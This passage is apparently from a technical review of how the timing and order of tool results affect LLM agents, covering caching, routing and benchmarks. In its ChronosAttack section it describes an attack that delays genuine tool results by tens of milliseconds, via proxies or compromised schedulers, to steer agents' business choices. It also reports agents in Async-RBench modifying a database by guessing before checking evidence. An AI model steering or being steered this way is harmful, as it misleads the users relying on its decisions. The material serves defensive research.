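Reordering raised the share of stored computation that the server could reuse from about 5% to 39% on MultihopRAG, a set of questions that need several documents, and from about 5% to 20% on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. Without the notes, reordering lowered accuracy by 0.1% to 3.3%, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to important documents landing in the middle of the prompt. Adding the notes recovered most of this loss and, on questions that need several documents, raised accuracy slightly above the baseline. This suggests that the models had been using position as a sign of importance,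 and that an explicit ranking can partly replace position.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that newer models are less sensitive to order, but their average scores on four text-classification datasets show no improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 averaged 86.9% with a random order and 86.7% with an optimised one, while the older GPT-3.5 averaged 82.9% and 83.0%. On three of the four datasets, GPT-5.1's scores under the two orders differed more than GPT-3.5's.

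In both systems, the order of the evidence depends on what other people have recently asked, not on how fast the tools are. Two users who ask the same agent the same question an hour apart can therefore cause it to see the evidence in different orders. To detect this, the developer has to run the same query after different earlier queries and compare the prompts, because swapping the tools' delays won't reveal it.

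### Result caches and old readings

A prefix cache lets the model process the same text sooner, whereas a result cache can give it different text from what a new call would return. Cached results also arrive sooner than new ones, so a harness that forwards results as they arrive will tend to put the oldest evidence first.

How often a stored copy is wrong depends on how long the cache keeps it and how quickly the facts change. Suppose a cache keeps each price for 24 hours, agents read it constantly, and supplier A changes its price at random moments, once a week on average. About 7% of reads then return an old price. If the price changes once a day on average, the share is 37%.

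An agent's context also works like a result cache. Results from earlier turns stay in it, so the agent can answer from them immediately instead of calling the tool again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models choose correctly between reusing an earlier result and calling the tool again. Their dataset, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios. The facts can change within seconds or minutes in 22 of them (e.g. stock trading), change occasionally in 25 (e.g. bookings), and rarely change in 29 (e.g. regulations).

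TicToc contains 1,864 conversations. Each ends with a question that the agent can answer from an earlier tool result, if that result still holds. Cheng and colleagues made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the final question, and asked at least five people per version whether the agent should call the tool again. They kept only the 3,016 versions with a clear verdict. People favoured a new call in 1,112 of these and a direct answer in the other 1,904.

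Each of 18 models then got a score, the average of two rates: how often it called the tool when people wanted a call, and how often it refrained when they didn't. Guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, which is unsurprising because the conversation didn't show how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%.

The timestamps made most models call tools more often overall, even when people thought a call unnecessary. The models also made more calls in longer conversations, as if they were judging a result's age by the number of messages since. Cheng and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of the written reasoning samples from six Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp.

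Telling the models to "be aware of the time elapsed" had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped some reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but few others. Small open models improved greatly after training on part of the dataset. Cheng and colleagues had removed the doubtful cases, so the low scores reflect mistakes on questions where people largely agreed. Newer models may do better. TicToc measures only whether a model decides to call a tool, so it doesn't show how often old results led to wrong answers.

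A result cache inside a tool is harder for an agent to handle than an old message in its context. The harness may put the current time on a result that the tool stored three weeks ago. If the agent becomes suspicious and calls the tool again, the cache may return the same copy. The agent can judge the data's age only if the tool reports when the source produced it.

### Do agents prefer fast tools?

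There is little direct evidence that agents prefer fast tools simply because they are fast. A direct test would offer a model two tools that differ only in their stated speed, with no deadline and no penalty for waiting, and count how often it chooses each. The closest studies instead examine how models choose when they know nothing about speed, how they use limited time, and how a separate program chooses for them.

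In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied the case where speed is not shown. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable APIs, for tasks such as weather forecasts and translation, and wrote 100 queries for each group. Each of seven models chose an API for every query five times, with the list reordered so that each API came first once.

The choices were far from even. Blankenstein and colleagues measured the share of choices that would have to change to make them even, which is at most 0.8 with five options. Averaged over the ten groups, this share was between 0.25 and 0.37 across APIs and between 0.17 and 0.50 across list positions. Models with no clear favourite API tended to rely on position, usually favouring tools listed early.

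The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely the API's description matched the query. Scrambling the descriptions shifted choices more than scrambling the names did. Familiarity also mattered. After extra training on text full of one API's details, a small model chose that API 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. But seven measured features of the APIs explained less than 40% of the variation in the models' choices. Latency wasn't one of the seven, and the models couldn't observe it before choosing.

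Speed could still affect which tools a model chooses, through the order of the tool list. If a harness collects tool descriptions from several servers and adds each server's tools as it answers, the fastest server's tools come first, and many models favour tools listed early. The result would look like a preference for fast tools, even though the model had no information about their speed. Sorting the list by name would remove the link between a server's speed and its tools' position.

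A developer could also write the latencies into the tool descriptions. This might well affect which tools agents choose, since descriptions strongly influence those choices. But praise alone may not be enough, because *BiasBusters* found that promotional wording had little consistent influence.

An agent with a deadline has good reason to take speed into account. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play text adventure games within a fixed amount of real time and delayed each move by zero, about 2, about 10 or about 50 seconds. With no delay, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones because they could make more moves. In the game *Detective*, a model with 8 billion parameters beat versions with 14 and 32 billion when the time limit was between 50 and 120 seconds. With the longest delay, the largest model scored best in all four games.

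When tools are slow, a model's own speed hardly matters. Suppose a small model needs 4 seconds to choose a move, a large one needs 12, and each has 300 seconds to play. With no tool delay, the small model can make 75 moves and the large one 25. If each move also takes a 50-second tool call, they can make only 5 and 4, so the quality of each move decides the game.

The same arithmetic limits how many sources an agent can consult when it gathers evidence. But the players in these games could not choose between a fast tool and a slow one, so the results don't show which they would prefer. Ma and colleagues also found that ordinary models hardly adjusted their reasoning to the time available. When they gave models three quarters of the time they normally needed for a set of mathematics competition problems, Qwen3-8B finished only 30% on time, compared with 53% for a version trained to keep track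 of time.

A preference for speed can also sit outside the model. An agent may request a web search, and a *router*, a program between the agent and its tools, decides which company's search service handles it. Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, show how such a program can come to favour fast, poor services. A common method gives each service a score by adding up weighted points for quality and subtracting weighted points for latency. Chu and colleagues divide quality by a measure of time instead:

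additive score = 0.4 × quality − 0.6 × latency

ratio score = quality / (1 + latency)

Quality runs from 0 to 1, and a latency of 1 means the service used all the allowed time. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 are one possible choice.

| Service | Quality | Latency | Additive score | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and poor | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Slow and good | 0.65 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.33 |

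The nearly useless service gets the highest additive score because its speed makes up for its bad answers. A service with zero quality gets a ratio score of zero, however fast it is.

Chu and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions with three sources of answers, which were right 64%, 52% and 12% of the time. The least accurate source was fast, and a router that learned from an additive score sent it so much traffic that overall accuracy fell to 41–46%. Their own router, which combines the ratio score with an estimate of quality for each query, reached 58–63% accuracy, and the average wait rose from 286 to 645 milliseconds.

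The latencies in these experiments came from a simulation. Chu and colleagues also measured three real search services, Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo, sending each of them 30 queries under three levels of load, 270 calls in all. Every call succeeded. The median latencies, in milliseconds, were:

| Service | Idle | Moderate load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 1,477 | 76 | 79 |
| Brave | 715 | 316 | 305 |
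| DuckDuckGo | 2,737 | 2,483 | 1,955 |

Brave was fastest when the services were idle, and Tavily was fastest under load. All three services got faster as the load increased, which is strange. If the later rounds repeated the same queries, result caches could explain Tavily's drop from 1.5 seconds to less than 0.1 seconds, but Chu and colleagues don't investigate the cause. DuckDuckGo, which represents the fast, weak service in the simulations, was the slowest in every real measurement. When Chu and colleagues reran their search test with the measured latencies, their router's answer score was 0.582 and the additive router's was 0.581. The additive score's flaw does harm only when the fast service is also the bad one.

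In such a system, the router chooses the service, and the model usually gets no indication of which one answered. The same tool may return evidence from Brave in the morning and Tavily in the afternoon. A developer who finds that an agent's answers change with network load should check which service handled each call before attributing the change to the model. This is possible only if the router logs its choices.

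## Experiments that change when tool results arrive

Logs can show that timing changed what an agent read, but researchers have to control the timing to find out whether it changed the agent's answer. Two studies from autumn 2026 do this. ChronosAttack delays genuine tool results by a fraction of a second so that they arrive in a different order. Async-RBench compares agents that get their subagents' reports one at a time with agents that get them all together.

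### ChronosAttack's set-up

Vashagh designed ChronosAttack as a security test. The attacker can delay each tool result by up to a fixed maximum, but can't change, add, remove or duplicate results, or make them arrive early. Vashagh used cryptographic hashes to check that their content stayed the same.

The agent had to make two business decisions. Each had three options (A, B and C) and three tool results, and the attacker wanted the agent to choose A.

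- For a cloud backup provider, the agent read reports on reliability, risk and cost, which naturally arrived in that order. Delaying the reliability report by 136 milliseconds moved it to the end.
- For a shipping partner, the agent read reports on delivery, claims and price. Delaying the delivery report by 66 milliseconds put the claims report first and left the price report last.

Vashagh tested four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model made each decision 30 times with the natural order and 30 times with the delayed order. The prompt told the models to consider all the evidence together and not to infer anything from a result's position.

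In these main runs, the model read one result at a time and made a provisional choice after each. Its earlier choices and summaries stayed in its context. Vashagh calls this the *stateful* condition. In the *stateless* condition, the model read all three results in a single prompt and chose once, with ten runs for each order. These prompts differed only in the order of the results, so any difference in the model's choices beyond chance is an order effect in the strict sense.

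### How the models' choices changed

The table gives the share of runs in which each model chose A.

| Model | Decision | Stateful, natural order | Stateful, delayed order | Stateless, natural order | Stateless, delayed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cloud | 0% | 83.3% | 10% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Shipping | 10% | 66.7% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Cloud | 100% | 6.7% | 100% | 100% |
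| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Shipping | 100% | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Cloud | 6.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Shipping | 13.3% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cloud | 46.7% | 93.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Shipping | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the stateful cloud decision, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose A in the natural order but chose it in 25 of 30 runs after the delay. Gemini chose A in every run in the natural order and in only 2 of 30 after the delay. Claude chose A twice as often after the delay, but never chose it for shipping in either order.

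These are small samples, so it is worth checking how much of the largest rise could be chance. For GPT-5.6 Sol's cloud decision, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11.4% in the natural order and from 66.4% to 92.7% in the delayed order. Newcombe's method combines the two into an interval for the difference, in percentage points:

lower limit = 83.3 − √((83.3 − 66.4)² + (11.4 − 0)²) ≈ 63

upper limit = 83.3 + √((92.7 − 83.3)² + (0 − 0)²) ≈ 93

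The delay therefore raised the rate by between 63 and 93 points, which chance can't plausibly explain. But this interval covers only the variation between repeated runs of one decision, so we can't use it to estimate the effect on another decision.

The same method gives a very wide interval for DeepSeek. Its stateful cloud rate rose from 2 of 30 to 4 of 30, which is compatible with anything from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 24. In the stateless condition, DeepSeek went from 0 of 10 to 5 of 10. Its small stateful changes therefore don't show that its answers are independent of order.

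Putting everything in one prompt did not reliably remove the order effect. It did for Gemini's cloud decision, with Gemini choosing A in every run regardless of order. But in Claude's stateless cloud runs, A choices rose from 0 of 10 to 10 of 10 in the delayed condition. If order had no effect, the chance that all ten A choices among the twenty runs would fall in the delayed condition is 1 in 184,756.

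Whether results arrive one at a time or together can change a model's choice even when their order is the same. With the reliability report last, Gemini chose A in 2 of 30 runs when it read the reports one at a time, and in 10 of 10 when it read them together. In the one-at-a-time runs (Vashagh's stateful condition), the model also wrote down a provisional choice after each report, so separate reading alone may not explain the difference. An agent that reads results one by one but makes no choice until the end might behave differently.

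### Why 66 milliseconds was enough

In another stateful experiment, Vashagh varied how far the order in which results arrived departed from the natural one. An *inversion* is a pair of results that arrive in the reverse of their natural order. Each figure below is the share of 15 runs in which the model chose A.

| Model | Cloud: no inversions | Cloud: one | Cloud: two | Shipping: no inversions | Shipping: one | Shipping: two |
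|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 6.7% | 86.7% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 20% | 13.3% | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 20% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

A single inversion, with at most 66 milliseconds of added delay, changed most of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in both decisions. Two inversions had less effect than one on GPT-5.6 Sol's shipping decision, while Gemini's shipping decision hardly changed until there were two. Three results can arrive in two different orders with one inversion and two with two inversions, so which results change places may matter more than the number of inversions.

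The table also shows how much the rates vary when the order stays the same. Claude chose A for cloud backup in 46.7% of the 30 natural-order runs in the main experiment, but in 26.7% of the 15 here. DeepSeek's natural-order rate for shipping was 13.3% in the main experiment and 33.3% here. Differences of 20 points between small sets of runs are therefore unsurprising, and a developer who sees one after changing the order would need more runs to tell whether the new order caused it.

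The 66-millisecond delay depended on the test's timings, not on a threshold in the models. Vashagh's program added the smallest delay needed for a result to arrive one millisecond after the result it was meant to follow, so the delivery report must have arrived 65 milliseconds before the claims report in the natural schedule. If the gap had been five seconds, the attacker would have needed a delay of slightly more than five seconds, and the model would have read the same text in the same order.

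Gaps this small can also close without an attacker. Chu and colleagues measured real search services and found that one service's median latency changed by 1.4 seconds between rounds, about twenty times the delay in the shipping decision. If a harness forwards results as they arrive and two tools usually answer within a tenth of a second of each other, ordinary network variation will sometimes cause the same inversion.

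An attacker who wants a particular order must control when results arrive. Vashagh suggests that an attacker could do this through software between the agent and its tools, such as middleware, a request queue, a proxy or a compromised scheduler. The two main delayed schedules each hold back only one result, so the operator of a single tool could also produce either schedule by answering late, if they could predict when the other tools would answer.

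Ordinary performance software can also change when results arrive. *LADS* (2026) describes a system in which many agents share one path to the server that runs the model, and a sender chooses which finished tool result to deliver next. This choice affects how long an agent waits and whether the server still has the agent's stored computation when it resumes. It can also change the order in which an agent gets its results, even if nobody intends to affect the agent's answers.

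Many agents are not exposed to this reordering. LangGraph's ToolNode, which Khan examined, returns parallel results in call order, so delaying one would make the model wait longer but wouldn't change what it reads first. The attack works only if the harness shows results as they arrive or collects them in completion order.

### How far the ChronosAttack results generalise

Vashagh chose the delayed schedules using GPT-5.6 Sol and then applied them unchanged to the other three models. GPT-5.6 Sol's results therefore show how much order can matter in cases picked because order affected that model, but they don't measure its effect in a typical decision. The other models' results may understate how much order can affect them, because a search for the schedule that most affected Gemini or DeepSeek might have found a larger change.

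The decisions may also have been unusually close. When Vashagh tried a defence that polls the model under all six orders, Claude's votes on the cloud decision split three to three between A and B in every trial. A small change in the weight of one report can tip a near tie, but would rarely matter when one option is clearly better. Two decisions of three options each are too few to show how often real decisions are close enough for order to matter.

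The tests also leave out much of what agents do in practice. Vashagh did not test a production system. The three results were fixed, no tool failed, and no call depended on another. An agent in real use might look for more evidence after a doubtful first report, which could correct an early mistake or make it worse.

The results don't show that models generally give more weight to whatever comes first. In the cloud decision, the delay moved the reliability report from first place to last. If that report favours A, GPT-5.6 Sol gave it more weight when it came last, and Gemini gave it more weight when it came first. If the report counts against A, the reverse is true. Either way, no single rule about first or last place explains both models, unless they disagree about which option the reports support. Developers therefore can't correct for order by assuming that the first result gets too much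 weight. They have to test the model their agent uses.

### Async-RBench's comparison of delivery methods

ChronosAttack's agents read three short results and made one choice. In Async-RBench, Zeng and colleagues tested longer jobs, in which a main agent has to combine its subagents' reports with its own work. The 200 jobs, 40 adapted from each of five existing benchmarks, include repairing software, editing documents and diagnosing a slow database.

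Subagents worked at the same time in separate workspaces, and each agent used the same model for the main agent and all its subagents. Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of delivering the reports:

- With batched delivery, the harness waited until every required subagent had succeeded, failed or run out of time. It then gave the main agent all the reports together in a stable order.
- With asynchronous delivery, the main agent kept working and received at most one new report per prompt. After each report, it had time for up to four responses by default before the next one could arrive.

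In asynchronous runs, a controller decided when to release each finished report based on the state of the task, such as which reports the main agent had read and which files existed. For example, it could hold back a correction until the main agent had written the file that needed correcting. This made runs easier to compare than if each report had arrived when its subagent finished. If the conditions for release were not met within a maximum time, the controller released the report anyway.

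Nine agents attempted every task three times with each delivery method, for 600 runs per agent with each method and 10,800 in all. The table shows how often they completed the tasks.

| Model | Batched | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.2% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.7% | 34.7% |
| GLM5.3 Flash | 25.5% | 20.8% |
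| Kimi K2.5 | 23.2% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash High | 18.3% | 12.3% |
| Mean | 29.7% | 26.0% |

All nine agents did worse with asynchronous delivery, by 1 to 6 percentage points. Any single agent's drop is weak evidence. Treating the 600 runs as independent gives each difference a margin of error of about 4 to 6 points, and only the drops for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini are larger than their margins. The consistency across agents is stronger evidence. If delivery made no difference and the agents were independent, all nine would do worse about once in 512 experiments. But the agents attempted the same tasks, so they are not fully independent.

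Eight of the nine agents also used more tokens with asynchronous delivery. GPT-5.6 Terra's main agent used twice as many, while its subagents used about the same number.

### Handling late, stale and conflicting reports

An agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to a late report, so Zeng and colleagues also scored how well the main agent responded to one chosen report in each task. For each of these reports, they wrote a hidden list of requirements covering what the agent had to change, leave alone, avoid doing, and check again, and what the final outcome should be.

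The score gives half its weight to the agent's actions after the report arrived and half to the outcome. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra was writing a research proposal when a report added requirements for speed and memory use. The agent added the requirements (1 point) and kept the original research goals (1 point), but never checked the revised proposal (0 points). Nothing was forbidden in this case, so the score for its actions was the average of three items, 2/3. The final proposal met all the requirements for the outcome, which earned a full 1:

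score = 100 × (2/3 + 1) / 2 = 83.3

Zeng and colleagues tested the score on three of the agents. A reference program written to respond correctly scored 96 to 99. When an agent's later actions came from a run in which it had never seen the report, the score was 4 to 16. The agents themselves scored 19 to 40, so the score does distinguish agents that use a report from agents that ignore it.

Three of the eight types of situation bear most directly on timing.

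| Situation | Example | Mean score | Lowest and highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authoritative report arrives late | The correct details of an invoice arrive after the agent has checked its summary table | 29.1 | 16.2 to 38.7 |
| A stale report arrives late | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement | 40.2 | 13.8 to 53.4 |
| Reports conflict | Evidence of duplicate database indexes arrives after the agent has ranked the likely causes of slow writes | 31.2 | 20.4 to 41.5 |

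The agent should revise its work when the late report is authoritative and leave it unchanged when the late report is stale. An agent that always trusted the newest message would tend to get the invoice right and the agreement wrong, while an agent that never revised its work would do the reverse.

Conflicts sometimes disappear once the agent checks what each report covers. In one task, the agent had to find and remove a secret from a software repository. The secret was absent from the current files and the reachable history, according to one report, but another listed it in an object that the history no longer referred to. Both reports were right, and the agent needed the second to finish the task. Trusting whichever report came last would have worked only by luck.

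Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average score across all eight situations, at 45.1, and Gemini 3 Flash High had the lowest, at 19.2. Agents did worst with repeated reports (8.6 on average) and failed subagents (12.2). Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every report raised their overall scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. The agents often handled new reports badly, but these results don't establish that asynchronous delivery was the cause, because Zeng and colleagues report the score only for asynchronous runs.

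An agent that finished before the chosen report arrived got zero, the same score as an agent that read the report and did everything wrong. A low score for late authoritative reports may partly reflect agents that stopped too soon. The eight situations also use different tasks, so a gap in scores between two of them may come from the difficulty of the tasks.

### Why the gap in task success isn't a pure order effect

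The 3.7-point gap between batched and asynchronous delivery is not a pure order effect, because the main agent read different reports in the two conditions. Zeng and colleagues ran the subagents again for each delivery method, so a subagent could find the answer in one run and miss it in the other. Some of this variation averages out over many runs, but it makes any single pair of runs hard to interpret.

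Some agents never read all the reports. In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B received one report and gave its final answer before another subagent had delivered a required set of plans. Ending the run cancelled that subagent, so the plans never arrived. In the matching batched run, the agent received both sets of plans and passed. This failure is a drawback of asynchronous delivery, but it came from missing evidence, so putting the reports in a better order would not have helped.

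Asynchronous delivery also gives the main agent more chances to act too early. In a data-recovery task, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 each opened a database before any report had arrived, without first making a backup or decoding its encrypted log. They then filled in records by guessing and gave one item the value 100 instead of 150. In the matching batched runs, both decoded the log and succeeded. No subagent supplied the full answer with either delivery method, so the important difference was whether the main agent examined the log before acting. Zeng and colleagues present the failed runs as examples and don't claim that asynchronous delivery caused the failures.

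The controller often released a report only after the main agent had done work that the report might affect, so late corrections were probably more common than in ordinary use. The gap in a real system could be smaller, but it could also be larger if reports often arrive all at once or when the agent is about to finish. The benchmark was not built to test either of these cases.

The comparison is most useful to a developer choosing between the two delivery methods, because it combines the effects of partial evidence, premature endings, and any effect of order. To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter would have to save one set of reports, replay it in different orders, and make sure the agent read every report before answering.

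### Other experiments

Waiting also did better in an independent comparison. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had a lead agent and its workers recreate 200 programs without seeing the source code, then scored the results with hidden tests. With minimal instructions, teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored about 6 points lower when the lead kept working than when it waited for its workers. That gap is well above the variation between repeated runs, as the standard deviation of the average score was at most 1.4 points. In the runs they inspected, the lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers did, much as in Async-RBench.

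The gap closed when the lead received detailed instructions, including one to collect every report first. They also told it to plan, write and test the program in separate stages, so the improvement may not come from waiting alone. The asynchronous teams also lost most of their time saving. With minimal instructions, they took 1.4 times as long as a single agent, and teams whose lead waited took 3.5 times as long. With detailed instructions, the figures were 3.1 and 3.8.

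Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever*, come closer to testing timing alone, because they replayed the same six documents in different orders and subtracted the variation between repeated runs in the same order. Timing had little effect on which further documents the agents found if they read all six before deciding whether to search, but a clear effect if they decided after reading two. This fits Xiao and Yu's finding that order changed the answers of nine out of ten models when the models searched for evidence, but had a detectable effect on only one when they had all the evidence from the start.

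## Separating position in the context from the steering of later search

A fast result can change an agent's answer through its position in the context or by changing what the agent looks up next. These effects need different remedies. If the model gives too much weight to whatever it reads first or last, the harness can hold the results and show them in a *canonical order*, which is fixed and doesn't depend on timing. Reordering won't help if the agent has already read a low price from supplier A, searched for more good news about A, and stopped without requesting the factory audit, because the audit isn't among the results.

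### Position when the model has all the evidence

The best-known position effect is "lost in the middle", named in a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues. The language models they tested tended to use information at the beginning or end of a long prompt and to neglect the middle.

There are two common explanations for why a document's position affects how much a model uses it. The first is that most language models use *causal attention*, which means that when the model processes a word, it can draw on earlier words but not on later ones. The first document can therefore influence how the model processes every later document, while the last can influence only the text after it, such as the question and the answer. This favours the beginning. The second is that training may teach a model to rely more on certain positions. The next word in a text often depends on the words just before it, which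 favours the end, and some tasks depend on an instruction at the start, which favours the beginning. Engineers have tried to correct both causes by changing the attention mechanism and by training on examples where the useful passage appears equally often in every position.

A passage's position in the context can have little effect on accuracy in practice. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen 2.5 7B with five passages, one with the answer and four weak distractors. The model answered 80.8% of questions correctly when the useful passage came first, 79.0% when it came second and 82.7% when it came last. Adding a highly misleading passage lowered accuracy more than moving the useful one. With the useful passage first, accuracy fell to 75.1% when the misleading passage was in the middle and to 72.9% when it was at the end.

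Cuconasu and colleagues then took the top five passages from a real search pipeline and tried them in five orders. Qwen scored 68.5% with the passages in order of relevance, 71.3% in the reverse order and 71.0% in random order. Putting the most relevant passages in the positions the model used best gave 71.7%. No order did significantly better than random order. They explain that search tools rank misleading passages highly too, so a favoured position helps the misleading passages as much as the useful ones. More than 60% of queries had at least one highly misleading passage among the top ten results.

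These were short factual questions put to now-old models, and average accuracy can stay level while individual answers change. Order matters more when two sources contradict each other. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small open-weight models on predicting whether a risk score would be high or low at the next time step. Each prompt contained two sources supporting opposite answers, such as a series of measurements and a written summary. The models were generally more accurate when the correct source came last.

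The largest errors came when an external tool's forecast contradicted the measurements. The measurements were right, and the prompt explained that the tool had analysed them. When the measurements came before the forecast, Qwen3 and Gemma models often scored close to zero, even though the measurements alone were enough to predict the answer. Putting the measurements after the forecast raised accuracy substantially. The forecast swayed Llama and Mistral models much less. Carletti and colleagues took each answer directly from the probabilities of the letters A and B, so the models could not reason first.

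Other models instead show a primacy effect, giving more weight to early evidence. In one classifier trained on the biology questions in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, the effect was 1.01 decibans, a logarithmic unit of evidence. That multiplies the odds by 1.26, enough to move a belief from 50% to 56%. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the primacy effect by about half a deciban.

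### An additive model of updating

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a formula for how a model combines new evidence with what it already believes. The formula uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale Bayes' rule is an addition, because each result adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. For a choice between two options, Kawada and Kellis's formula is:

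new log-odds = (1 + *a*) × old log-odds + new evidence

If *a* is zero, the model follows Bayes' rule and order makes no difference. If *a* is positive, the model exaggerates its earlier belief with each new result, which produces primacy. If *a* is between −1 and 0, the earlier belief shrinks with each new result, which produces recency. Each update multiplies the old log-odds by 1 + *a*, so an agent that keeps 80% of its old log-odds has an *a* of −0.2.

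In the supplier example, the audit has a likelihood ratio of 4, the reviews 1/2 and the price 3. Their logarithms are 1.386, −0.693 and 1.099. Suppose the agent starts from even odds and multiplies its log-odds by 0.8 before it adds each result. By the end, it has multiplied the first result by 0.8 twice, the second once and the third not at all. If it reads the audit, then the reviews, then the price:

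0.64 × 1.386 + 0.8 × (−0.693) + 1.099 = 1.431

This corresponds to odds of 4.2 to 1, or about 81% for A. If it reads the price, then the audit, then the reviews:

0.64 × 1.099 + 0.8 × 1.386 − 0.693 = 1.119

The odds are now 3.1 to 1, a probability of about 75%. Bayes' rule gives 86% in both cases. The table shows all six orders, along with a stronger recency effect.

| Reading order | Bayes' rule (multiplier 1) | Multiplier 0.8 | Multiplier 0.56 |
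|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, price, audit | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Reviews, audit, price | 86% | 85% | 84% |
| Price, reviews, audit | 86% | 82% | 79% |
| Audit, reviews, price | 86% | 81% | 76% |
| Price, audit, reviews | 86% | 75% | 61% |
| Audit, price, reviews | 86% | 75% | 59% |

The reviews are the only evidence against A, and they count against it most when they come last. A harness that delivers a slow, negative result last would make such an agent too pessimistic, while delivering it first would remove most of the result's effect. The agent still prefers A in every row.

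Kawada and Kellis tested the formula on nine open-weight models with arithmetic problems. They measured the probability each model assigned to various answers, then showed it a proposed answer and measured how the odds changed. For example, a calculator might report 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is really 127. The multiplier on the model's earlier belief was between 0.20 and 0.65. It was lower when the proposed answer came from a tool (0 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85), so the models relied less on their earlier beliefs after a tool result.

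They also showed the nine models two messages in both orders, and all nine gave the later message more weight. The formula predicts this direction, but fitting it to single messages overestimates how much order matters. Based on the values of *a* from the single-message tests, swapping the two messages should have changed the final log-odds by 0.47 to 0.91 for each unit of difference in their strength. The measured change was 0.08 to 0.44. An order effect of that size would correspond to a multiplier between 0.56 and 0.92, which is why the table uses 0.8 and 0.56.

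The formula also treats an exact repeat of a message like any other new message, but models largely ignored repeats. It assumes that the effects of separate results can be added together, which isn't always true. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, the combined effect of a supporting result and a matching opposing one differed from the sum of their separate effects by 7.54 decibans, a factor of 5.7 in the odds, for Qwen3 without reasoning or extra training.

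### When the first page of results steers the search

The formula describes a model that reads whatever it is given, but an agent also chooses what to read. Xiao and Yu studied such agents with invented facts, so the models couldn't answer from memory. A typical question was who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Each collection had three documents supporting the right name, two supporting a wrong one, and some unrelated documents.

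The agent could make up to three tool calls to search the collection or open documents. Its first page of results always contained one document for the right name, one for the wrong name and one unrelated document, each with a nine-word preview. Xiao and Yu swapped the positions of the right-name and wrong-name documents and left everything else the same. In a separate condition, the model had no tools and got all five relevant documents in full. Either a right-name or a wrong-name document came first, and the other four followed in random order.

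The first two columns of figures show how many percentage points more often the model gave the wrong name when a wrong document came first. The last two cover only searches where the wrong document came first, and show how often the agent gave the wrong name depending on whether it had opened a document that supported the right name.

| Model | Increase when searching | Increase with all evidence | Wrong after opening a correct document | Wrong without opening one |
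|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 66% of 181 | 100% of 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 69% of 193 | 29% of 7 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 22% of 159 | 100% of 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% of 198 | 100% of 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 0% of 58 | 43% of 142 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 12% of 175 | 100% of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 16% of 190 | 100% of 10 |
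| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 34% of 165 | 51% of 35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 34% of 106 | 17% of 54 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 4% of 192 | 100% of 8 |

The increases when searching are statistically clear for every model except Fable 5, which returned so many empty responses that its true change could be anywhere from −8.5 to 28.5 points. With all the evidence in the prompt, only Qwen3-Next's increase is statistically clear. GLM-5's increase is small partly because it declined to pick a name in 89% of its searches.

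Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong names for different reasons. Opus 5 opened a correct document in only 58 of 200 runs, and all its errors came from the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened a correct document in 193 of 200 runs and still gave the wrong name in 69% of them. A harness that made both agents open a document for each name might prevent Opus 5's errors but would do little to reduce GPT-5.6 Sol's.

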